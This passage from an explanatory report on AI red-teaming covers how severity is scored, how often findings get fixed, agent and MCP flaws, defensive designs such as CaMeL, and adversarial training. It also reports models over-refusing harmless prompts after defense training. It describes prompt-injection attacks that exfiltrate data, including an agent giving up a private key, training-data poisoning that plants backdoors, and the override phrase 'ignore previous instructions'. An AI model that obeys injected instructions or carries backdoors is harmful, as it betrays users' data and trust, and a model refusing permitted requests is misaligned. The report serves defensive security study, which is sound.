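where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the example of two systems that both fail half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%.

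The problem is worse for rare failures. If an attack works 0.05% of the time and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the measured rate will be about 1%, and nearly all the recorded successes will be errors. The email assistant test doesn't have this problem because a simple program can check whether the scammer's exact link is in the summary.

### How bad is it?

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to rate a conventional flaw. The rater answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account, whether a victim has to do anything, and how much the attack damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and anything above that counts as critical.

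For example, in January 2025 the security group Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. Attacks of this type get malicious instructions into an AI system, make it look up private data, and have it put that data into the web address of a link to the attacker's server (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high), according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both raters agreed that the attack was easy, worked over the internet, needed no account and no action by the victim, and exposed confidential data. But Microsoft also judged that the attack reached beyond the flawed component into other parts of the system and allowed some tampering with data, while the database's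 raters judged that it did neither. Under the CVSS formula, the wider reach raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the tampering raises it further to 9.3.

The first disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on where an AI assistant ends. People who treat the assistant and the documents it can read as one system will say the attack stayed inside it, while those who treat the documents as separate will say it got out. People dispute the boundaries of conventional software too, but the question is unavoidable for an assistant that reads everything its user can read.

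CVSS also doesn't record an attack's success rate. Raters can only mark attack complexity as low or high, so an injection that works 1% of the time may get the same score as one that works 30% of the time. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency rated EchoLeak differently, by answering a set of questions meant to help organisations decide how urgently to act. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the answers as no known exploitation, total technical impact, and yes, an attacker could automate the attack. The last answer is useful for AI findings because an attacker can use automation to repeat an attack with a low success rate until it works.

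CVSS is least suited to rating harmful content. Intigriti, which runs bug-bounty programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, distinguishes two cases in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. If an injected instruction makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's order, CVSS applies because confidentiality has been breached. If the chatbot gives biased or dangerous advice, it harms people and the company's reputation, and the CVSS formula doesn't measure either kind of harm.

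Microsoft (2023) announced its own severity classification for AI flaws in August of that year, so that outside researchers and its engineers could discuss reports in the same terms. It has three categories: manipulating a model's response to a request, manipulating the model during training, and using the model's answers to infer secrets such as its training data. For prompt injection, Microsoft bases the rating on what the attacker gains and on whether the victim has to do anything. Applied to the email assistant, the rules give different results depending on what the hidden instruction achieves:

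| Result of the hidden instruction | Rating |
|---|---|
| The assistant sends private data to the scammer without any action by the user | Critical |
| The summary contains a link that sends private data to the scammer when the user clicks it | Important |
| The summary contains a false warning that urges the user to call a phone number | Content-related issue |

The example in the record above requires the user to click, so its rating is Important. A link that installs malware probably deserves the same rating, since malware can act on the user's behalf, although Microsoft's table doesn't mention that case.

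The model made the same mistake in all three rows, and the result in the last row is the least satisfactory. A researcher demonstrated the false phone warning against Gemini in 2025, and it could cost a victim a great deal of money. But because the attacker only influences the text of the summary, Microsoft's rules exclude the flaw from the security scale and refer it for assessment under the company's responsible AI principles.

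The classification also excludes attacks that get a model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer. That was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but it looks less reasonable for agents. In the company's own red-team work on agents, published in 2026, many of the most damaging attacks began by extracting details of this sort. A rater could still give the complete attack a high rating, but a tester who found only the first step would have little reason to report it.

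A newer scheme from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, tries to account for what an agent can do (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The rater starts with a CVSS score and adjusts it using ten factors that make a flaw in an agent more dangerous, a multiplier for the level of threat, and an allowance for defences already in place. According to AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, the factors include how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use. An assistant that can send email should therefore score higher than one that only writes summaries, even if the same hidden sentence misleads both.

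This improves on a score that ignores the agent's powers, but it requires more judgements. Two competent raters disagreed about EchoLeak using only the CVSS questions, and ten further factors give raters more to disagree about. OWASP includes a caveat about scales whose ranks are not evenly spaced. Arithmetic on such ranks can produce a decimal figure that is no more exact than the opinions behind it.

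For the email assistant, Microsoft's rules are the easiest to apply consistently, because they depend on facts that a tester can demonstrate. None of these schemes replaces a measured success rate, so a useful report gives both.

### Who can fix it

At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes. The red team can therefore criticise a design without having to defend its own solution, but every finding needs an owner in another team, and AI findings often have several possible owners.

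The company that trained the email assistant's model could make it less likely to follow strangers' instructions. The assistant's developers could stop giving it invisible text or stop displaying its links. The customer's administrators could restrict which mailboxes and files it reads. Majumdar and colleagues note that a flaw in one AI system may also exist in others, and that several parties may be able to address it. Each can reasonably think another is better placed to act.

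Deciding who would fix EchoLeak was simple because Microsoft ran the whole service. It repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and customers didn't have to do anything, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). A company that builds an assistant on someone else's model can't repair a flaw in the model on its own. Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the security-testing company Cobalt, says in SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025) that such a company has to replace the entire model with an updated version, so it depends completely on the supplier to produce one.

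A model's supplier is not always responsible when an attacker fools the model. Shadow AI Watch reports that the Australian security company CyberCX found applications whose developers had left the model to decide who the user was and what they were allowed to see. With the right prompts, testers could get the model to treat them as someone else. A better model might have taken longer to fool, but the developers' mistake was giving the model that job, and they could correct it themselves.

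Some findings should stay open. Majumdar and colleagues point out that organisations don't have to address every risk a red team finds, provided they know about it. A company might reasonably accept that its chatbot occasionally writes a bad poem about a competitor. An open finding is more worrying if nobody has decided to accept it.

### How many findings get fixed

The best public figures come from Cobalt, whose testers attack customers' systems for a fee. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analyses the results. Its *State of Pentesting Report 2025* covers more than 16,000 penetration tests over ten years, and the 2026 edition covers more than 16,500 over five years. The table combines figures from both reports with details from SC Media and Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026). "Serious" findings are those the testers rated high-risk or worse.

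| Measure | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| AI findings rated serious | 32% | 32% |
| All findings rated serious | 13% | 12% |
| Serious AI findings resolved | 21% | 38% |
| Findings in APIs resolved | Over 75% | 77% |
| All findings resolved, whatever their severity | 48% | 52% |
| Median time to resolve a serious AI finding | 19 days | 36 days |

In both years, organisations resolved a smaller share of findings from AI tests than from any other type of test. The fairest comparison in the 2025 report is of serious findings, of which organisations resolved 21% in AI tests and 69% overall.

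The 2026 report also gives a much higher figure, with the typical organisation resolving 86% of its serious findings. That figure comes from calculating a rate for each organisation and taking the typical one, so a company with five findings counts as much as a company with five thousand. The other rates pool the findings. If nine companies each fix nine of their ten findings and a tenth fixes 300 of its 1,000, the typical company fixes 90%, but only 35% of all the findings get fixed. Comparing the 86% with the 38% for AI would therefore exaggerate the difference. The 77% for APIs is a better comparison, and it is still about twice the AI rate.

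Median repair times can also mislead, because they count only the findings that somebody repaired. A team that fixes one trivial flaw in a day and ignores everything else has a median of one day. The median time to resolve a serious AI finding nearly doubled in a year, and Cobalt argues that this reflects progress. In its account, teams fixed only the easy problems in 2025, and by 2026 they had started on problems that required a redesign, a new model or help from a supplier. This explanation is plausible because the share of findings they resolved rose at the same time.

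For this reason, Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) uses the half-life, the time it takes to close half of all findings, including those still open. Across every type of test, the half-life of serious findings was 10 days at the best organisations and 249 days at the slowest tenth. If organisations never close more than 38% of their serious AI findings, those findings will not reach a half-life.

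Cobalt sells penetration tests, so alarming figures are good for its business. Its customers all pay for testing, so they are not a random sample of organisations. Part of the gap may also arise because AI tests are newer than most others, which has left organisations less time to fix the findings. But organisations that fixed serious AI findings usually did so within weeks, so the lack of time alone probably can't explain why most serious AI findings remained open.

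A second dataset supports the claim about severity. CyberCX (2026) analysed more than 7,500 security assessments over three years and reported that half of its penetration tests of AI applications had at least one severe finding. Shadow AI Watch gives the rate for ordinary web applications as 26%. CyberCX's percentages can't be compared directly with Cobalt's, because CyberCX counts tests with a severe finding and Cobalt counts the findings themselves, but both put AI at roughly two to three times the ordinary rate. Like Cobalt, CyberCX sells tests. Its announcement gives no figures for repairs, so only Cobalt's data support the low resolution rate.

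Among the types of test in CyberCX's announcement that involved no AI system, social engineering had the highest rate of severe findings. 77% of the tests in which testers tried to deceive a client's staff produced one. This evidence suggests that AI systems are less secure than websites but more secure than an office's staff.

### Why findings stay open

In TechIntelPro's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year* (2026), Ollmann attributes the poor resolution rate largely to problems inside the models, which security staff often can't fix themselves. Cobalt's breakdown of AI findings partly supports this explanation. Prompt injection, which no patch removes, was by far the most common type at 37.6%.

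But prompt injection doesn't account for most of the findings. Another 10.2% concerned software that relied too heavily on a model's output, for example by passing it unchecked to another program, and 4% concerned models with more power than they needed. The organisation that builds the application can fix both. Ollmann told SC Media in 2025 that many of the findings involved old kinds of application flaw and missing checks on input and output. If so, organisations could fix a good part of the backlog themselves but haven't.

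The rise from 21% to 38% in one year also supports this. Nobody found a way to eliminate prompt injection between the two reports, so the improvement probably came from fixing flaws that were already fixable and limiting the damage the rest could do. Google's second lesson, that some attacks may not have simple fixes, applies to the model's mistake but doesn't justify leaving an application's other flaws unfixed.

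Ollmann's other explanation is that companies hurry to release AI features and bring in their security teams late or not at all. Managers may not notice the resulting backlog. In Cobalt's survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, while only 15% of the people doing the work agreed.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or closely with red teaming of generative AI, including company red teamers, contractors, engineers, a product manager and university researchers. Eleven described red teaming that began only after the software had been built, and four described it happening just before public release. By then a serious finding meant expensive rework and a delayed launch, so the organisation had a motive to resist it.

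Some of the resistance was open. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Red teams were often too weak to object. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Other organisations accepted findings but set themselves a low standard. An engineer at an e-commerce company said it would "aim to be the second least" compliant company in AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out while others were worse. A company with that policy will fix only the problems that might attract a regulator's attention.

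The study can't establish how common any of this is, because the researchers found participants through social media and personal recommendations, more than half had less than a year's experience, and all worked in one country. But their accounts show how a finding can remain open even when everybody understands it. Ren and colleagues were told of a weather-prediction product whose red team had reached the underlying systems and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The leadership was furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The flaw was in the architecture, and the defenders had no way to repair it.

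## Fixes outside the model: which established security controls work

Engineers can fix many weaknesses in an AI product without changing its model. They can restrict who may alter a file, replace an outdated program, or remove a permission that a component doesn't need. Security teams used these controls long before language models existed. In a Google report, Fabian and Crisp concluded that such controls can significantly reduce the risk from many attacks on AI. They also predicted that most attacks on real AI systems would be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats.

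How well an established security control works for an AI system depends on which weakness the attacker uses. Access controls protect a model file as they would any other file. But they can't correct a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email, so engineers mostly have to limit the damage this can cause.

### Access control

Access control determines who can read or change something. In Google's example of the student who retrained an essay-grading model to reward the word "Serendipity", the developers had built several defences against prompt injection but forgot to restrict access to the model. If only two engineers had been able to alter it, the student could not have retrained it. Access to the training data needs the same restriction, because Fabian and Crisp also describe a version in which the attacker inserts "Serendipity" into all the top-graded essays in that data instead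 of altering the model directly.

Access control also makes it harder to steal a model. A thief who has phished one engineer still has to compromise an account that can open the model file, which is harder when fewer accounts can.

However, these restrictions don't prevent a slower kind of theft. The attacker opens a website offering the same service as a competitor, passes customers' questions to the competitor's model through a paid account, and saves the answers. With enough questions and answers, the attacker can train a similar model. Access control doesn't block these requests because the attacker's paid account has permission to make them.

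### Updating and isolating components

The video-processing product that Microsoft's red team broke into shows how two established controls work together. The product used an out-of-date copy of FFmpeg, a common open-source program for reading and converting video. The old version had a flaw that allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make a network request for them. This helps the attacker because machines inside a company's network are often set up to accept requests from each other, so a system may answer a request from a neighbouring server that it would refuse from the internet.

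Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the attack in four steps:

1. The testers scanned the services that the application used.
2. They wrote a malicious m3u8 file. This type of file is a playlist, a short text that tells a video program where to fetch the pieces of a video. A crafted playlist can point to an address inside the company's network instead.
3. They sent the file to the service, where the outdated FFmpeg processed it.
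4. They watched the service's responses for details of internal resources.

Someone who was only supposed to upload videos might therefore have been able to reach systems meant for the company's own software. The engineers updated FFmpeg to a secure version and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. The update removed the known flaw. The isolation protects against undiscovered ones, because FFmpeg can't reach an internal address even if another crafted file causes it to send a request there.

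A second case had a conventional fix. Researchers found they could reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the length of each token as it crossed the network, because the encryption did not hide token lengths. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the attack exploited no weakness in the model, and that only a more secure way of sending the data could mitigate it.

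### Old flaws in new agent software

Connecting agents to other software has brought back many familiar security mistakes. The most common standard for these connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. A developer writes an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as "search the calendar" or "send an email". Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it needs, called arguments. The AI application passes the descriptions to its model. When the model chooses a tool, the application sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which carries out the action and returns the result.

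Microsoft reports that MCP-related software accumulated 99 CVEs (numbered public records of security flaws) in 2025. He, Patel and Wang (2026) applied stricter criteria in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* and counted far fewer. They retrieved 119 records from the CVE database for January 2025 to February 2026 but kept only 24, of which 17 dated from 2025. They removed 72 because the description didn't mention MCP in an AI context. The abbreviation is also used in other fields, including chip packaging and Linux drivers. They don't claim that their set is complete, so the true number for 2025 is probably between 17 and 99.

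There is more agreement about what kind of flaws these are. He and colleagues attribute 18 of their 24 flaws to programs that failed to check their input properly. The largest group was command injection, in which an attacker inserts their own command into one that a program is about to run. Arve Kjoelen, a former security chief at McAfee, attributed roughly 60% of 99 MCP flaws to command injection, according to the security company Helmet's article *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*.

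One example is Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The server placed the arguments it received directly in a Git command, so an attacker who could influence those arguments could add a command that copied private files from the developer's computer to the attacker's. The server also had a setting that was supposed to confine it to one project's folder, but it didn't check paths properly, so a path beginning with "../", which means "go up one folder", led out of that folder. Anthropic fixed both flaws in December 2025 by checking the arguments and paths before using them.

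Programmers could have made these mistakes decades ago, and fixing them requires no knowledge of AI. The model gives more people a way to exploit them. An attacker usually has to send input directly to a vulnerable program, but He and colleagues point out that prompt injection can also influence a tool's arguments. A sentence in a web page may be enough if an agent reads it and then calls the flawed tool.

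Larger surveys also find ordinary flaws. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 live MCP servers on the internet and led to 68 published security advisories. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, calls the ecosystem's weaknesses "mundane". The results of automated searches need careful reading, though. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to look for vulnerabilities in more than 19,000 collections of MCP server code, and only 4.1% of the flaws it identified were exploitable.

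### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It connects to messaging apps and email and can run commands on the machine. It became extremely popular in January 2026. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* reports that a security audit late that month listed 512 vulnerabilities, eight of them critical.

The number of reported flaws is a poor guide to how many an attacker could use. OpenClaw says it received 1,309 vulnerability reports between 10 January and 30 April, published 535, and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 reported as critical. The project has an interest in dismissing embarrassing reports, and even the 535 flaws it accepted are a lot for less than four months.

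Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 of the project's advisories by the part of the system they affected:

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that connects the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging platforms | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Software that carries out the model's tool requests | 69 | 14.7% |
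| Isolated environment for running tools | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

A recurring access-control mistake in the messaging connections was to check senders against the owner's approved list using identifying details that could change on the platform. The command rules tried to recognise each command from its text, and attackers got around them by writing the same command another way.

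Some OpenClaw installations had no effective access control. Kaspersky reports that a researcher found nearly a thousand open to the internet without authentication. By default, OpenClaw trusted any connection from the computer it was running on. Some owners used another program on the same computer to pass it traffic from the internet, so every stranger's request looked local. Another researcher used this kind of access, which a password requirement would have blocked, to read months of chats and run commands with full administrator privileges.

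These figures probably understate prompt injection, because advisories mostly record flaws that somebody can repair in code. Only 2.3% of the advisories concern what the model reads. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis* argues that in many of the largest MCP-related breaches, the systems operated as designed. Helmet sells protection against such breaches and so has an interest in this argument, but a demonstration with the OpenClaw agent supports it. Matvey Kukuy, the head of an AI company, sent an email containing an injected instruction to an inbox linked to the agent, then asked the agent to check the mail. It handed over a private key from the computer. Fixing the gateway and the messaging connections wouldn't have prevented that.

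### Checking where models and tools come from

A provenance check establishes who produced a file and whether anyone has altered it since. A publisher can use a secret key to compute a digital signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If an attacker changes even one character of the file, it no longer matches the signature.

These checks are important for models because loading a model file can run an attacker's code. Fabian and Crisp explain that many formats store a model as a series of operations for the computer to carry out, and an attacker can add their own. In their example, someone downloads a model advertised as rating photographs by beauty, and loading it installs malware. They recommend protecting model files with the same measures companies already use for software from outside suppliers.

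A valid signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest, because a criminal can sign a malicious add-on as easily as anyone else can sign a safe one. In less than a week in early 2026, attackers published more than 230 malicious add-ons for OpenClaw. Kaspersky says they posed as trading bots, financial assistants and other useful tools. Users can't rely on reputation either. *Same Name, Different Server* found almost no link between an MCP server's security and its popularity, freshness or licence.

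Microsoft recommends combining signatures with version pinning and a scan of tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Pinning means continuing to use the exact version that somebody has reviewed. Without it, a supplier could replace a harmless tool with a malicious one after the review. Tool descriptions need the same care as code because the model may follow any instruction they contain.

### Poisoned training data

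The strongest claim in Google's third lesson is about protecting models from poisoning and backdoors. The controls for this work much better on a company's own data than on text from the web. The essay grader's developers can lock their training set and record every change. But a company that trains a model on web pages doesn't control those pages before it collects them, and someone may have bought an expired domain and changed its pages by then.

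Fabian and Crisp cited research suggesting that an attacker needed to control only 0.01% of a dataset to poison a model. This could be taken to mean that larger models were harder to poison, because they are trained on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. In October 2025, a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger ones proportionately more text.

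The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. They were trying to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

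The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. At the older figure of 0.01%, an attacker would have had to supply 26 million tokens, or about 15,500 documents of the average length used in the study. The 250 documents that were enough made up 0.00016% of the training data, about one-sixtieth of the older figure. A percentage is therefore a poor way to express the difficulty of poisoning. If the number of documents needed stays nearly constant, a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to put them without requiring more work. The two figures come from different experiments, so they don't show that poisoning became sixty times easier between 2023 and 2025.

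A constant number is also bad for spot checks. Suppose a reviewer examines one document in every thousand, chosen at random. The chance of missing all 250 poisoned ones is

(1 − 0.001)^250 ≈ 78%

Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on examples of complying with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. The backdoor's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

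These results don't show that an attacker could put a useful backdoor into a finished commercial assistant by publishing 250 web pages. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the researchers don't know whether a more complicated one, such as forwarding private emails on a trigger, would take more documents. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted during the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

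Defenders also have the advantage of acting second, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text in advance and the developer can inspect both the data and the trained model afterwards. But for data from the web, developers have to rely on these inspections for much of the protection that access control gives a private dataset.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't transfer

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by name. A careless programmer might build the command by pasting whatever the customer types between two quotation marks. If a customer types Smith, the database receives this command:

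```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith'
```

An attacker types `Smith' OR '1'='1` instead, and the command becomes:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith' OR '1'='1'
```

In this attack, called SQL injection, the attacker's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every order, and the website shows the attacker everybody's purchases.

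A parameterised query fixes this. The programmer sends the database a command with a placeholder where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever the attacker types only as a name to look up, so the programmer doesn't have to predict what attackers will type. If an attacker enters `Smith' OR '1'='1`, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody.

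David C warns that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. Prompts have no equivalent of SQL's placeholders, since the model processes instructions and data as one run of text. Marking an email as data makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is even weaker, because an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly.

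David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually repair a conventional confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

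Bullwinkel and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They expect prompt injection to become much less of a problem without being eliminated, as buffer overflows did through layers of defence. In a buffer overflow, input too large for its allotted memory spills into neighbouring memory, where it can change what a program does. But some of the defences against buffer overflows rely on a separation that language models lack. For example, David C mentions processors that tag each area of memory with its purpose and enforce the distinction.

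Even a complete fix can take a long time to be widely adopted. Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, and according to David C, the attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites that depended on SQL databases had dealt with the risk. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications.

### Least privilege and checks on output

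If nobody can guarantee that a model won't follow injected instructions, designers have to plan for cases where it does. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information it was given.

Least privilege limits what an attacker can do with that output. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model reads something, its privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote it. A stranger can't open files on the user's computer, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Under this rule, OpenClaw could still have read Kukuy's message but couldn't have accessed the private key.

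Ordinary permissions are often too broad to work well as a security control. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an isolated system is allowed to send email, a misled model can still leak private data in a plausible-looking message. The permission covers email in general, but whether a message does harm depends on its contents and recipient.

Output checks catch dangerous results before anything acts on them. A conventional program can remove every web address from the email assistant's summary, including the scammer's link. It can also refuse to load images from outside addresses, since a misled model could hide private data in an image's address. These checks are reliable because a program can recognise a web address without judging why the model wrote it.

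However, a simple program can't tell whether a sentence is true. In the attack on Gemini that Figueroa reported, the summary contained only a false security warning and a phone number. Removing phone numbers would stop that version of the attack, but it would also remove numbers the user needs, such as one in a message from their dentist. Human approval has proved unreliable as the only safeguard.

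### Designs that contain a misled model

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted input, the design should make it impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. This protection holds even if the attacker fools the model completely, because the software around the model enforces it.

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Suppose a user writes, "Find the amount on Priya's latest invoice and email it to my accountant." Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the system would work like this:

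1. The first model, the planner, sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches Priya's latest message, extracts the amount, looks up the accountant's address and sends the result.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It is the only component that can use tools.
3. When the program needs the amount, the interpreter gives the email to the second model, the reader. The reader has no tools and can only return a value.
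4. The interpreter attaches a tag to the value, recording where it came from and who may see it. Before using a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a scammer, the reader may try to follow it. But the reader can't forward anything, and the planner never receives the instruction. The plan has no step for forwarding the inbox, so the attacker can only change the value that the reader returns.

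CaMeL needs the tags because a false value can still do harm. If the user asks to send a contract to "the address in Priya's email", an injected instruction could get the reader to return the scammer's address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a recipient's address comes from an untrusted email and keeps its "untrusted" tag. A policy can use that tag to block private documents from going to untrusted addresses, but the policy in the example checks only the message's subject and body, so the untrusted address gets through. The interpreter enforces whatever policy it has, so the protection depends on someone writing a good one.

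*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system from Microsoft called FIDES. Its planner tracks labels for whether information is confidential and whether it is trustworthy, and fixed rules determine which actions the labels permit. FIDES can also hide selected information from the planner. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for measuring resistance to prompt injection, this increased the range of tasks the agent could complete securely.

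All these designs give up some usefulness for security. CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it sees any tool's output, so it can't work out the output format by looking, as an ordinary agent can. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that agents using CaMeL needed extra documentation of each tool's output format to complete a reasonable share of their tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* treats this as a modest burden because developers only have to write the documentation once.

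The cost is higher when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner has to prepare for many possible situations. The plans became much longer:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo tasks | Computer-use tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
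| Points where the plan branches | 4 | 40 |

These numbers measure how complex the plans are, not how many tasks failed. But when a plan has to cover forty decisions in advance, there are many more chances to leave something out, and the program may have no instruction for an unexpected window.

### What the email assistant gives up

An email assistant could use all of these controls together. Its planner would see only the user's request, and a reader without tools would process the messages. Ordinary software would remove links and outside images from the summary, and it would send email only to addresses that the user had typed or saved. Each restriction stops an attack but also takes away something useful:

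| What the hidden instruction asks for | What happens | What the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Show a malicious link | The software removes it | Give the user a working link to track a parcel |
| Forward the inbox to the scammer | The plan has no such step | Carry out "do whatever this email asks" |
| Send a document to the scammer's address | The policy blocks it because the address came from an email | Reply automatically to an address that a sender provides |
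| Save a false instruction for later sessions | The reader can't write to memory | Learn the user's preferences from their messages |
| Add a false warning with a phone number to call | The warning appears in the summary | Nothing, because no control stops the attack |

Losing these features matters little for an assistant that only summarises email, since most users can open the original message to find a link. It matters much more to someone who wants an agent to handle routine correspondence, because much of that work is doing what other people ask for by email.

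The false warning gets through every control because the product is meant to show the user text from a model that has read the email. Separating the model that reads the email from the tools protects the user's files and accounts, but the user still sees what that model wrote. Developers can make the warning less likely to appear only by changing how the model responds to the hidden text, for example by training it on such attacks.

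## Fixing the model by training it on attacks

A programmer who repairs a faulty line of code can usually be sure that the old input no longer triggers the fault. In Microsoft's video-processing case, engineers removed the known flaw by updating FFmpeg. A language model has no single line of code that makes it follow a stranger's instructions. Its response to an email depends on billions of weights, which also affect its responses to everything else. To stop the email assistant from repeating a scammer's false warning, developers have to train the model further and then check how its behavior has changed.

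Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The arithmetic resembles the gradient-based attack on a photograph, except that the developers change the model and leave the input alone:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and η sets the size of the step. The loss L now measures how far the model's response is from the one the developers want, such as an accurate summary without the false warning. The developers repeat this step over many examples. Each step makes the wanted response to one email a little more probable, but also slightly changes the model's responses to other inputs in ways the developers did not choose.

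After training, the model may therefore resist the emails it trained on but still follow the same instruction when it is worded differently, or it may start refusing harmless text.

Li, Yu and colleagues measured the second problem in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026). They tested two small models, Llama 3 and Mistral, that had been trained to resist prompt injection using other researchers' methods. Each test prompt contained two harmless exam questions. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the original Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. After training with a method called StruQ, it refused the second question 90% of the time but the first only 6%. Li and colleagues explain that injected instructions tend to come late in the training examples, so the model had learned to reject whatever came late.

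Adding a single word that is common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", to a harmless prompt had a similar effect, raising refusals by up to 50%. Other technical terms did not raise refusals. An email assistant with this fault might refuse to summarise a message from the IT department. A test that counts only blocked attacks would miss the fault and give the model a good score.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

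Because one round of training rarely gets this right, developers alternate between attacking and training. An early public example is Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), which describes how the company prepared a family of small language models, one of them small enough to run on a phone. Each round of what Microsoft calls a "break-fix" cycle had five stages:

1. Collect examples of safe responses, including new ones aimed at problems the red team had reported.
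2. Train the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary ones.
3. Run benchmarks for safety and general quality, and choose the best versions.
4. Give those versions to the red team, which worked independently of the people doing the training.
5. Identify the remaining weaknesses and use them to plan the next round.

The red team imitated users who asked directly for harmful content and users who tried to get it through published jailbreaks, encodings such as base64, or conversations that escalated gradually. After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to prompts the red team had used. This result is weak evidence of how well the models resist new attacks, because Microsoft had written some of the training examples in response to the red team's reports.

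Microsoft also measured refusals with XSTest, a public set of 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer. The 250 include harmless questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, that share a word with dangerous requests.

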